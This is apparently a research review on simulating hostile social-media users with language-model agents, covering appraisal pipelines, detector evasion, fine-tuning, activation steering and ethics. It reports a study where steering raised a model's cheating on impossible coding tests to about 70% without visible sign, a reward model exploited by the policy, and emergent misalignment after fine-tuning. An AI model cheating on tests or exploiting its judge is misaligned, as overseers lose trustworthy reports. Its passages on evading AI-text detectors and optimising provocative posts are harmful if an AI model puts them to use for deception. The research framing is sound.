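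In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared such judgements with people's. They gave 200 volunteers and 200 agents five stories, including one in which somebody takes your usual seat in a cafeteria and smirks. Both groups rated how disrespected and angry they would feel, whether they would want revenge, what they would do, and whether retaliation would be right. The questions follow social information processing, a theory that divides a reaction into noticing cues, interpreting them, choosing a goal, thinking of responses and evaluating them.

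The agents' answers varied less than people's and included fewer extremes. Their answers to different questions were also much more strongly correlated. For example, the correlation between willingness to threaten somebody and willingness to hurt them was 0.86. A person can be furious and still decide that revenge isn't worth the trouble, but agents that gave one hostile answer tended to give others. Measuring only an agent's anger would miss this problem.

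Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then made agents interpret the cues, set a goal and evaluate possible responses before acting. They tested the method on three Reddit discussions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score rose from 0.626 to 0.745 for matching users' stances and from 0.613 to 0.697 for matching their emotions.

The new agents also had a more elaborate memory, so the appraisal steps may not explain the whole improvement. The error in the population's average attitude fell by about half, from 0.108 to 0.052, but the error in how widely attitudes varied fell only from 0.087 to 0.082. The method seems better at correcting the average attitude than at reproducing differences between users.

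### Choosing a strategy for an argument

"Argue" is still a vague instruction. Marta could cite the timetable, appeal to the rules, threaten to report the poster or propose a compromise. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) lets people practise difficult conversations, such as a dispute with a boss. Before writing, GPT-4 chooses among eight strategies from research on conflict, including threats ("power"), appeals to rules ("rights"), facts and concessions.

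The system also rates each message from 1 to 5 on how likely it is to calm the conflict, and keeps the earlier ratings in the prompt. Two of the paper's authors, one trained in conflict theory and the other a graduate student researching interpersonal conflict, ranked replies from four versions without knowing which version wrote each reply.

| Version | Rating (higher is better) | Typical fault |
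|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 21.2 | Gives in too early |
| Strategy only | 24.1 | Gives in too early |
| Conflict rating only | 25.6 | Stays angry whatever the user does |
| Strategy and conflict rating | 28.6 | Neither too agreeable nor too stubborn |

Choosing a strategy helped but wasn't enough, because an agent could still choose to concede. The record of the conflict's intensity kept the agent from giving in at once, much as a lasting emotional state might. The agent also needed to recognise when the other person had done something that deserved a softer reply.

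The ordinary prompt did about as well as the full system in the first three turns of a conversation but fell far behind in the last three, so this method probably matters more for feuds than for single replies. The replies were judged on whether they resembled those of an expert playing a role for teaching, which isn't how people argue online. Unlike a useful practice partner, a stranger on a forum may stay angry after the user says the right thing.

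### Tests on Weibo controversies

*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao et al., 2026) combines most of these ideas in one simulator. Each agent has six emotions, including anger and disgust, that rise when it reads emotional posts and fade afterwards. A language model updates the agent's beliefs and infers its motives, such as venting or seeking justice. The model then chooses an action and a target, plans the reply's emotion, stance and style, and finally writes the text.

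The researchers simulated three controversies on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. They compared POSIM with a version that made the decision and wrote the text in one step, a version that did all the reasoning in one call, and a simple program that drew each user's actions from their past behaviour. These are the results for a dispute over a public figure's expensive earrings and one over a harassment case at Wuhan University.

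| | Past behaviour | Single step | Single call with reasoning | POSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in mix of actions, earrings | 0.427 | 0.289 | 0.394 | 0.193 |
| Error in mix of actions, Wuhan | 0.318 | 0.237 | 0.229 | 0.073 |
| Error in average sentiment, earrings | No text | 0.319 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
| Error in average sentiment, Wuhan | No text | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.203 |

POSIM did best on all four measures. The most informative comparison is with the single-call version, which also reasons about beliefs and motives before acting. POSIM's advantage over it suggests that separate steps help. The comparison with the single-step version is less clear because that version also lacks the explicit beliefs and emotions, so POSIM's better tone could come from prompts that encourage emotional behaviour.

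POSIM's agents can like, repost, comment or write original posts, but they can't dislike. An angry comment also counts as the same action as a friendly one of the same length. So although the agents' mix of actions matches people's, this doesn't show that agents disapprove as often as people do.

### Does a preset rate build in the result?

If a researcher sets dislikes to 10% and the simulation produces 10% dislikes, the match is not evidence that the simulation is realistic. The same objection applies to less obvious settings. POSIM's code moves each agent's emotions towards those of its neighbours, and some agents start with beliefs such as "the harsher the words, the more satisfying it feels". Zhang, Qiao and colleagues present the resulting spread of emotion as evidence of realism. For example, shifts from calm to agitated comments were 4.78 times as common as shifts in the other direction.

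This shows that the code works as intended, but the only benchmark was a theory that predicts a ratio above 1, so a simulation in which anger grew twice as fast would also have passed. Testing realism would require the same ratio from the real Weibo comments.

POSIM's most striking finding, that sympathetic messages meant to calm people sometimes made sentiment more negative, could have a similar cause. This may also happen on real platforms, but POSIM uses a formula that adds the emotions detected in a post to the reader's own. If a consoling message mentions grief or anger, the formula could increase those emotions in the simulated reader even though a real reader would feel comforted. Rerunning the experiment without the formula would show how much of the effect depends on it.

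Researchers accused of building in the result usually reply that they can fit the settings on one dataset and test them on another. On the Spanish site Menéame, for example, 8% of votes on stories about politics in general were negative, compared with 17% on stories about the war in Ukraine. If a researcher fits a model with one fixed rate to the political stories, it will also predict 8% for the war stories, about half the actual rate. A model that has learned what readers object to might predict something close to 17%, which would be a success because that figure wasn't used to fit the model.

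Such a test is informative because a program can fail it. The program that drew on users' past behaviour used real rates, but it matched their actions in the Weibo controversies worse than any other version. Past behaviour may be a poor guide to how people react to a sudden scandal, or the program may have been too crude.

The two datasets also have to be properly separate. If researchers divide the votes at random, votes by the same user or in the same thread will appear in both datasets, and a model can score well by memorizing those users and threads. Holding out entire users, subjects or months is a harder test. POSIM partly meets this standard by building each agent from posts written before the simulated period.

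Even a model that passes may fail when the platform changes. Users might dislike less if their votes became public, and a model fitted only to anonymous votes can't predict by how much. To test a prediction about this effect, the researcher needs data from a platform that has already changed who can see votes.

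## Making the wording closer to real replies

Even if a simulator correctly predicts that Marta will argue with a post against bus lanes, the model may have her thank the author for raising an important issue. Researchers have tried to make replies more realistic by changing the prompt, picking the best of several drafts, training models on real posts and altering models' internal activity.

### Five set-ups and a classifier

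*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI replies to the same messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. The AI replies, each one sentence long, came from nine open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. Most of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

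The researchers trained a classifier to tell human replies from generated ones, using an equal mix of both, then tested it on replies it hadn't seen. 50% accuracy would mean it was guessing, so lower accuracy means more realistic replies. Each of the five set-ups adds something to the one before.

| Set-up | What it adds | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain prompt | A request for a short reply | Starting point |
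| 2. Persona | GPT-4o's description of the user's interests and style | Almost none, sometimes a slight rise |
| 3. Examples | Ten of the user's own earlier replies | Falls by 2 to 6% |
| 4. Retrieval | Earlier posts by the user that bear on the message | Falls by another 2 to 10% |
| 5. Fine-tuning | Further training on real replies | Falls for some models, rises for others |

When models were given only a persona, the usual method in simulations, detection accuracy never fell below 85%. The best set-up for each model typically lowered it by about 10%, but even the models that were hardest to detect were detected 75 to 85% of the time.

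Example replies probably work better than descriptions because a description leaves too much open. If Marta's persona only describes her as a blunt bus driver, the model may write politer replies than she would. Giving it ten of her real replies shows how blunt she is.

### Toxicity after calibration

Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on measurable features, such as word length, emoji, sentiment and toxicity, to find out which ones distinguished the agents' replies from real ones. With persona prompts, toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all the models. With the best set-ups, emoji and hashtags mattered much less, but toxicity was among the top three features on X and Reddit. Toxicity became less important on Bluesky.

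Toxicity moved up the ranking on X and Reddit, but the gap in toxicity between agents and people didn't necessarily grow. The ranking shows relative importance, so a feature can rise just because researchers have fixed the others.

The ranking also doesn't show whether the agents were too mild or too harsh. Other studies suggest that they are usually too mild, but when Nudo and colleagues put users' own tweets in the prompt, two Google models wrote more toxic replies than people did. Examples could therefore make some models too harsh instead of too mild, and toxicity would still distinguish the agents from people. A researcher should compare the average toxicity of agents and people directly.

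Counts of emotional words show the same weakness. After calibration, many differences in vocabulary between agents and people had disappeared, but the two still differed in their use of positive words on Bluesky and X and of negative words on Reddit.

### Base models and bigger models

Text from base models was harder to detect as AI-written than text from instruction-tuned models. This fits the finding that base models are better at predicting people's moves in long bargaining games, and it suggests that researchers should at least try a base model for writing replies.

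But a model can be hard to detect and still get the emotions wrong. With persona prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the model Apertus were among the hardest to detect, yet they were also among the models whose vocabulary differed from people's in the most categories. On X, they were two of only three models that still showed such differences after calibration. A base model may be convincing because it writes untidily, as people do, even if it says the wrong things.

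Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than much smaller models, and sometimes did worse. That is only one large model, but the result gives no reason to expect that a bigger model alone will fix the tone.

### Picking one of 20 drafts

Researchers can also choose among a model's drafts without changing the model itself. Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 replies to every message, then tested two ways of selecting one. The first picked the draft that a classifier scored as most likely to be human. The second picked the draft closest in meaning to what the real user had written, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones.

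Choosing the most human-sounding draft usually cut the main classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. Choosing the closest draft had a smaller and less reliable effect on detection, but raised similarity a lot:

| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best set-up, most human-sounding draft | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
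| Best set-up, draft closest in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Sounding human and saying what the person said seem to be largely unrelated goals in Pagan and colleagues' results, although they conclude that the two goals compete. The two selection methods picked the same draft 5 to 10% of the time. Two unrelated methods would agree on one draft in 20, or 5%, and methods with competing goals would agree less often than that. Without any selection, the best set-ups already had a similarity of only about 0.16 on X and 0.20 on Reddit, so picking the most human-sounding draft barely lowered it. Most of the loss in similarity came earlier, with the changes to the prompt and the model.

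Low similarity isn't always a fault either. Marta could answer the same post by complaining about the timetable or by mocking the author, and both replies could be realistic even though she wrote only one.

A simulation of new events has no real replies to compare drafts with, so it can use only the first kind of selection. That selection could also help with anger. If each draft independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, 20 drafts would have a 46% chance of including at least one toxic reply (1 − 0.97²⁰), which the simulator could use when Marta is supposed to be furious. But drafts from the same prompt tend to be similar. Qwen 2.5 often gained very little from selection, apparently because its 20 drafts were too much alike.

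### Fine-tuning on real tweets

Fine-tuning looks much better in *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), which studies how propagandists might produce convincing posts. The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on up to 2,000 tweets about random subjects, for between 3 cents and $26 per model. The models then wrote tweets about 11 controversial topics, including abortion and Brexit. Each prompt described the topic and stance of a real tweet without quoting it.

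| Model | Detection before fine-tuning | Detection after 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% |

These figures come from a classifier trained on output from the same model. Human judges did worse, correctly identifying the source of a tweet 61.2% of the time for the ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% for the fine-tuned one.

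The study also has one of the few direct measurements of negative language before and after fine-tuning. Dawkins and colleagues used a list of offensive words to compare GPT-4o's tweets with human tweets. They paired every generated tweet with every human one, then subtracted the share of pairs in which the human tweet was more offensive from the share in which the generated tweet was. The result was −0.11 for the ordinary GPT-4o, meaning the human tweets were somewhat more offensive, and 0.02 for the fine-tuned version, which is practically no difference.

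A word list doesn't detect contempt expressed in clean language, and the prompt had already specified the model's side. Still, this is good evidence that a small set of ordinary tweets can raise the model's swearing and insults to a human level.

### Offensive replies in the right places

Agents could post the right number of insults overall but aim them at the wrong posts. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) come closer to testing for this in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, where they compared each generated reply with the one the user actually wrote. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on English and German replies to politicians on X. The version without fine-tuning had only examples of the user's earlier replies in its prompt.

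The table shows correlations between the classifier scores of generated and real replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that agents were more offensive exactly when people were.

| | English, examples only | English, fine-tuned | German, examples only | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Hate | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

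In English, fine-tuning helped agents use offensive language in more of the places where real people did. The gain for hate is uncertain, because the correlation varied widely between test samples. The German results are poor, perhaps partly because Münker and colleagues scored German replies with classifiers trained on English, which may have misjudged both the agents' replies and the real ones. They also had about 185,000 German replies to draw on before filtering, compared with 17.8 million English ones.

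The English results may also overstate the improvement. BLEU, which measures the overlap in exact wording between generated and real replies on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.019 to 0.239. The second score is surprisingly high for open conversation, where people can answer the same post in many ways. The study used only the most active users, and some of them may post nearly the same reply repeatedly, which would make them easy to imitate.

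Correlations also don't measure the level of hostility. If every agent's score were a tenth of the real user's, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulation would still be far too polite. Dawkins and colleagues measured the level of hostility, and Münker and colleagues measured where it occurs. A simulation needs to get both right, so a future study should report both for the same agents.

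### Why the fine-tuning results differ

The studies' findings conflict less than you would expect from their titles. Dawkins and Münker fine-tuned only instruction-tuned models, and Pagan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning often helped those models. They found that it did the most harm to base models, which had less of an assistant's style to remove.

Pagan's models also had less to gain from fine-tuning, because their prompts already included ten examples and relevant earlier posts. GPT-4o in Dawkins's experiment had neither, and its first attempts were full of emoji. It also had an easier task, because its prompt contained the opinion to express, while Pagan's models had to work out what a particular user would think.

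The final detection rates are similar, at 71.6% for the best fine-tuned model in Dawkins's study and 70 to 80% for Pagan and colleagues' calibrated models. In Dawkins's study, detection fails mainly when the detector has no examples from the fine-tuned model. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to 49.4% on GPT-4o's tweets. That matters for catching propaganda, but somebody running a simulation has all the agents' text and should use the stricter test, a detector that has examples of it.

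The safest way to start is to give the model examples of a user's replies and relevant earlier posts. Fine-tuning is worth adding to an instruction-tuned model, but researchers should test a base model with and without it.

### Models trained to play people

Several groups now train models to imitate people instead of assisting them. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary models are too agreeable when simulating people because they were trained to be helpful. The team therefore started with base versions of Qwen3 and trained them on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, including Reddit threads, film dialogue and psychology experiments. Each example came with a description of the speaker, which another model often inferred from the conversation.

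One measure of success is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts real people's words better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely next words or word pieces. This training lowered the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter model from 12.5 to 5.0. UserLM, an earlier model trained on the user's side of chatbot conversations, scored 8.4. The new model had an advantage in this comparison because the test conversations came from the same collections as its training data.

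After further training on individual tasks, the model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 benchmarks, more than any single leading commercial model. Zhou and colleagues also found that its replies were closer to people's in length, formatting and word choice. These results are promising, but they don't measure how often the model insults or contradicts people.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to be mistaken for a particular person. During training, another model read the user's history and two replies, one real and one generated. It then gave a score s from 1, if the real reply seemed much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the generated one did. The reward was

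r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

Because of the cap at 5, a reply that seems much more human than the real one scores no higher than one that seems slightly more human. Without the cap, the model learned to exploit the judge.

With the new method, people who saw a real and a generated Reddit comment side by side picked the generated one 50% of the time, so they couldn't tell them apart. With ordinary fine-tuning, they picked it 41% of the time. Training the model to match the content of the real reply did about as well on Reddit (52%) but worse in chatbot conversations (50%, compared with 57% for the new method).

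Wang and colleagues found no trade-off between sounding human and matching what the user really said. Replies from the two methods were about equally similar to the real ones. This is consistent with the results on picking drafts, because training can change the whole range of drafts a model writes, while selection can only choose among the drafts it already produces.

The 50% on Reddit is less impressive than it seems, because people are poor judges of short posts. Dawkins's volunteers did barely better than chance on tweets that a classifier identified 71.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report no toxicity or sentiment scores in their main results. In one of their examples, the real Reddit comment is sharp, GPT-5 answers at length like an assistant, and the new model gives a plausible human reaction. We can't tell from one example whether the model writes angry replies as often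 as people do.

Other new models are mostly meant for conversations with assistants. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that real users used a median of 34 words to convey each part of a request. The closest simulator, UserLM-2.0, used 59, and those outside its family used 77 to 315. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains on users' own explanations of why they sent a message, which could help a model learn what provokes people.

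*HumanLM* (2026) is closer to social media because its data includes reactions to news and political opinions. Its model reasons about the user's stance and emotion before writing. That could direct anger better than copying style alone, but researchers should test offensive replies separately, because a high average realism score could come mostly from calm ones.

### Steering a model from the inside

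Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the training. While a model processes text, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, and some directions in that space correspond to emotions or traits. Researchers can push the state along one of these directions as the model writes:

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here h is the internal state, v is the direction for an emotion, scaled to length 1, and n is the typical size of the state. The researcher chooses the strength α. At α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as large as the state, and a negative α pushes the state away from the emotion.

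Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotions in the internal states of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters feeling it. To get the anger direction, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over the angry stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text.

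Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic. Steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher, and steering it towards "angry" also made it harsher. In one test, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters, and Claude normally disagrees politely. Steering away from "loving" (strength −0.1) made it blunter, while steering away from "calm" by the same amount made it swear and tell the user in capitals to see a psychiatrist at once. The choice of emotion can therefore determine whether a reply is curt or exaggerated.

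Steering can affect choices as well as tone. When Claude chose between pairs of activities, steering it towards "hostile" while it read an activity's description lowered that activity's Elo score by 303 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, a drop that size takes an option from winning half its comparisons to winning about 15%. A simulator could perhaps steer an agent in the same way while it reads a particular post, making it more likely to dislike that post but not the rest of the feed.

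These effects don't always show in the text. In coding tasks with impossible tests, Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model from less "desperate" to more "desperate", which raised its rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, sometimes with no sign of emotion in what it wrote. A researcher who steers agents to improve their tone should therefore check whether the agents' votes and follows have changed too.

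Outside researchers can steer open models, but not closed ones such as Claude. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and met 9 of 11 criteria for reproducing it, although steering behaved differently. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) covers character traits, including evil and sycophancy, instead of emotions. Reducing sycophancy may do little for an agent that is too kind to strangers. Anthropic has also found a direction for assistant-like behaviour in several open models, and steering away from it might make an agent sound less like a helper.

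Agreeableness itself may be harder to steer. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which directions for the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness, detected the traits well but were less effective at changing them.

### Steering towards a human baseline

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared steered answers with people's. Their simulated survey respondents read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, then rated the doctor's possible motives for reporting the colleague or keeping quiet. When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B rated self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague lower than people did.

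The same thing happened when people and the model explained a similar story in their own words. Depending on the version, 8.5 to 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's answers. When the story included a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93%. This resembles the agents that approve by default and become hostile when given a cue. It could matter on a forum, because a reader who never suspects bad motives has less to be angry about.

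Wu and Shi also estimated how strongly the model represented each motive internally. For the hostile motives, these estimates didn't differ detectably from the ratings, so the ratings didn't seem to understate the suspicion represented inside the model. Pushing the model along a hostile direction raised the ratings of both hostile motives to the human level. The rating for duty, which was often too high, fell only when the push was strong enough to make other motives overshoot, so no single setting could correct all the ratings.

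None of these studies steered agents on a simulated social network and compared their replies or votes with people's. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, but its automated ratings measure how well the model shows a trait and stays coherent. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) is closer to a simulation because it measures how much money a steered model shares and whether it cooperates with a partner.

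A test on a social network should include posts that people don't object to, because constant steering towards anger could make agents angry even at those, as a persona that says "You are rude" can. A simulator that already tracks Marta's anger could use it to set the steering strength, so that her replies aren't steered until somebody calls the drivers lazy.

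## Studying hostility without producing harmful text

Angrier agents can make a simulation more realistic, but they also write abuse that somebody has to read, store and keep off real platforms. Many studies don't need the text of that abuse. If Marta defends bus lanes and another agent attacks her for it, the simulator can record the attack at different levels of detail.

### How much hostile content a study needs

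| What the simulator records | Example | What it can be used to study | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reaction | Dislike | Ranking, chains of votes, removing the dislike button | Why the user objected, and all verbal abuse |
| A labelled act | "Insults the author" | Feuds, retaliation, many users attacking one | How bad the insult was |
| A labelled act with a severity score | "Insults the author, 0.9" | Escalation, and bans above a threshold | What the insult was about |
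| A mild paraphrase | "Tells her she knows nothing about traffic and should leave" | Which claims provoke people, and how an argument develops | Tone, sarcasm and slurs |
| Full text in a closed system | The insult itself | Toxicity classifiers, and how agents' wording compares with people's | Nothing, but the risks are greatest |

A simulator that chooses an agent's reaction before writing any words can stop after that choice, so it can produce reactions, labels and scores without generating hostile text.

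Labels can make moderation look too easy. A simulated moderator can identify every insult from the label the program assigned, while real moderators have to judge from the words. Even Pournaki and Olbrich often disagreed about whether a tweet was criticism or antagonization, so a simulated moderator should misread some of the labels too.

A severity score should measure how abusive a reply is, which the output of a toxicity classifier doesn't.

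Agents may respond less strongly to a paraphrase of an insult than to the insult itself. Researchers could check this by running a few hundred exchanges twice, once with the full text and once with a paraphrase or label. If the targets retaliate and leave equally often in both versions, the rest of the study can omit the full text.

Researchers need the full text when they are studying the wording itself, for example to test whether a classifier catches sarcasm. They can generate it in a closed system, where the agents can't post to a real platform and only the research team can read what they write.

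### What a severity cap removes

Researchers might also allow hostile replies but limit their severity. For example, the simulator could soften any reply with a severity score above 0.6 until it scores 0.6.

| Number of replies | Severity without the cap | Severity with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean of all 100 | 0.103 | 0.097 |

The mean falls by only 6%, so a researcher who checks only the average would hardly notice the cap. But the cap removes every severe reply. Suppose one reply of 0.9 is enough to drive somebody off the forum. Without the cap, a user who gets 50 replies has a 64% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). With the cap, the chance is zero, which leaves a study of harassment with no severe replies to examine but has little effect on a study of everyday rudeness.

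It is better to limit how harmful the written text can be without limiting the severity score. The simulator can store a severity of 0.9 and show the other agents a paraphrase with that score, without ever writing the insult.

A model that refuses to write abuse puts a limit on hostility that the researcher didn't choose. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had pairs of agents debate controversial topics, with toxicity set to one of four levels, and counted the arguments exchanged before each debate ended.

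| Average number of arguments | No toxicity | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.8 | Too few debates |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.7 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 8.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 20.1 |

Llama, the largest model, refused most of the heavily toxic debates, so the study lacks results for it in the most severe condition. This matters for the study's conclusion that toxicity slows smaller models more. Moderate toxicity, the highest level all three models completed, lengthened debates by 25% for Llama, 63% for GPT-OSS and 58% for Mistral, so Mistral, the smallest model, wasn't the most affected. Some studies use models with weakened safeguards.

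### A reminder to consider other people's feelings

Hashemi and Macy, who studied toxic agents on Chirper.ai, also tested a way to make them less harmful. They call it Chain of Social Thought, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers.

Hashemi and Macy asked each of 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether it would share one of those posts again. The prompt for half of the agents included a request to "consider how your post can affect others emotion". These agents were 43% less willing to share the post.

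The result concerns agents' stated willingness, which Hashemi and Macy distinguish from what agents would actually post. The reminder also suggests which answer the researchers want, and models trained to follow instructions tend to give the suggested answer.

If the reminder does work, it is useful for agents that share a platform with people, but it would worsen the existing bias in a simulation of people. Toxic items are already less than half as common on Moltbook as in people's news discussions, and a 43% cut would leave them about a quarter as common. An agent that reliably stops to be considerate can't simulate someone who insults a stranger, whether that person hasn't thought about the stranger's feelings or wants to hurt them.

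The reminder might also discourage harmless disagreement. Hashemi and Macy asked only about toxic posts, so asking agents about blunt but civil ones would be a useful follow-up.

A simulation could still study the reminder itself. Some platforms have asked people to reconsider before posting something offensive, and researchers could show a message like this to half of the agents. They would then need human data on the same message for comparison.

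### Text that leaves the study, and people who have to read it

Hostile text can leave a study when researchers publish their data, quote it in a paper or store it where a search engine can find it. Agents based on real users' accounts, like those of Nudo and colleagues, need particular care, because readers who see an abusive reply with a user's name attached could think that person wrote it.

Agents can also reveal private information. Brach and colleagues searched their Moltbook data with pattern-matching software and found that agents had publicly posted 140 strings that looked like passwords, 48 that looked like keys to online services, and seven that looked like recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers masked these strings before releasing the dataset and accept requests to remove material.

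A team with hostile text could publish the labels and scores and give the full text only to researchers who apply for it. Other researchers could then check most of the statistics without spreading the abuse.

Someone on the team still has to read the text, because classifiers make too many errors to be used alone. If 2% of replies are severe and the team needs human labels on 200 of them, annotators would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen replies. Selecting replies with a classifier shortens the work, but then nearly everything the annotators read is abuse, and they never see the severe replies that the classifier misses. Mixing in ordinary replies, limiting the length of sessions, letting people stop without losing pay, and recording labels instead of text where the study doesn't need the text would all reduce the strain on annotators.

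### Agents on real platforms

An agent that imitates angry users well could pose as one of them. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models perform well with only five to ten examples of a user's past writing. An attacker could copy that many from a public profile and run many accounts whose replies vary too much for simple detectors to catch.

Withholding realistic agents would keep a ready-made tool from people who lack the skill to build one, though it would not stop a determined attacker, since fine-tuning a convincing model is cheap.

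A simulator can help an attacker even if its agents are never used outside it. The attacker could show 1,000 versions of a post to a simulated audience and publish the one that starts the most fights. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that simulations built to test policies can also optimise manipulation. Recording only reactions and labels doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to count the angry responses.

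Researchers can create the same problems by testing hostile agents on a live network. Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues (2026) object in *BotVerse* that this deceives users and involves them in an experiment without their consent. In a closed system, nobody outside the research team interacts with the agents.

### What hostile training data does to a model

Fine-tuning on real comments is one of the better ways to make agents' wording realistic, but training on a narrow kind of harmful data can damage a model broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the original experiment, in which models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not. If that result carries over to social media, presenting abusive comments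 during training as the words of a particular character may help prevent this damage.

To test how social media posts affect a model, Brach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 Moltbook posts at three strengths, then repeated the training with the same number of Reddit samples. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests how often a model picks the true answer to questions that invite common misconceptions. To measure alignment, they had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rate answers to open questions from 1 to 100.

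| Model | Correct on TruthfulQA | Alignment, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.6% | 93 ± 4 |
| Moltbook, low strength | 23.1% | 91 ± 4 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80 ± 15 |
| Moltbook, high | 18.7% | 93 ± 7 |
| Reddit, low strength | 20.9% | 93 ± 4 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75 ± 17 |
| Reddit, high | 21.4% | 87 ± 3 |

Truthfulness fell by more than a third in every case. It fell about as much with Reddit posts by people as with Moltbook posts by agents, so Moltbook would have looked uniquely harmful without the Reddit comparison.

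The evidence on alignment is weaker. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline on Moltbook, but the most heavily trained Moltbook model scored about the same as the original. The large drops appear only at medium strength, where the margins of error are so wide that the true change could be small.

Brach and colleagues didn't choose either dataset for its hostility, and the Moltbook posts contained very little open anger. The test therefore measures the effect of training on social media posts in general. To isolate the effect of hostility, researchers could train one model on calm Reddit replies and another on the same number of abusive ones.

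Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, come closer to such a test. They collected human-written web documents, many about villains, domination or the abuse of power, and fine-tuned open models on them. They then counted the models' harmful answers to eight open-ended questions.

After training on cleaned-up versions of the documents, at most 4.6% of a model's answers were harmful, and another 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. After training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents, the harmful share reached 10.8%, with only 5% incoherent. Real hostile comments may therefore be safer training data than abuse written by a model.

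That reassurance is limited because Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the important difference was the model's phrasing or the question-and-answer format. Reddit data consists of comments and replies, which are closer to the riskier question-and-answer format than web pages are.

The risk of training on hostile text also depends on which examples are used. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% produced them only 20% of the time. Because a dataset's size is a poor guide to its risk, researchers should test the finished model.

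*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models misbehaved most on prompts that resembled their training data. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. A model trained on forum abuse might therefore misbehave mostly in forum threads, where researchers want hostility anyway. But nobody should reuse that model to moderate a real forum or advise its users.

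### What providers and ethics rules allow

The usage rules for commercial models restrict this research without clearly prohibiting it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit threats, intimidation and harassment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bullying or humiliating individuals and coordinating harassment. Marta is fictional, so an insult to her harasses nobody, but neither policy states whether simulated abuse between fictional users is acceptable. Using an agent that copies a real person is harder to defend.

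Both companies also prohibit bypassing their safeguards, although Anthropic exempts people with prior authorization. Anthropic requires authorization to train a model on Claude's outputs, so a team would need it to fine-tune an open model on angry replies written by Claude. OpenAI prohibits using its models' outputs, including labels and scores, to train substitutes for those models. It is unclear whether a model that imitates forum users counts as a substitute.

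Anthropic also prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. A long simulation in which agents abuse one another might seem to break this rule, although a researcher could argue that a study with a purpose isn't needless.

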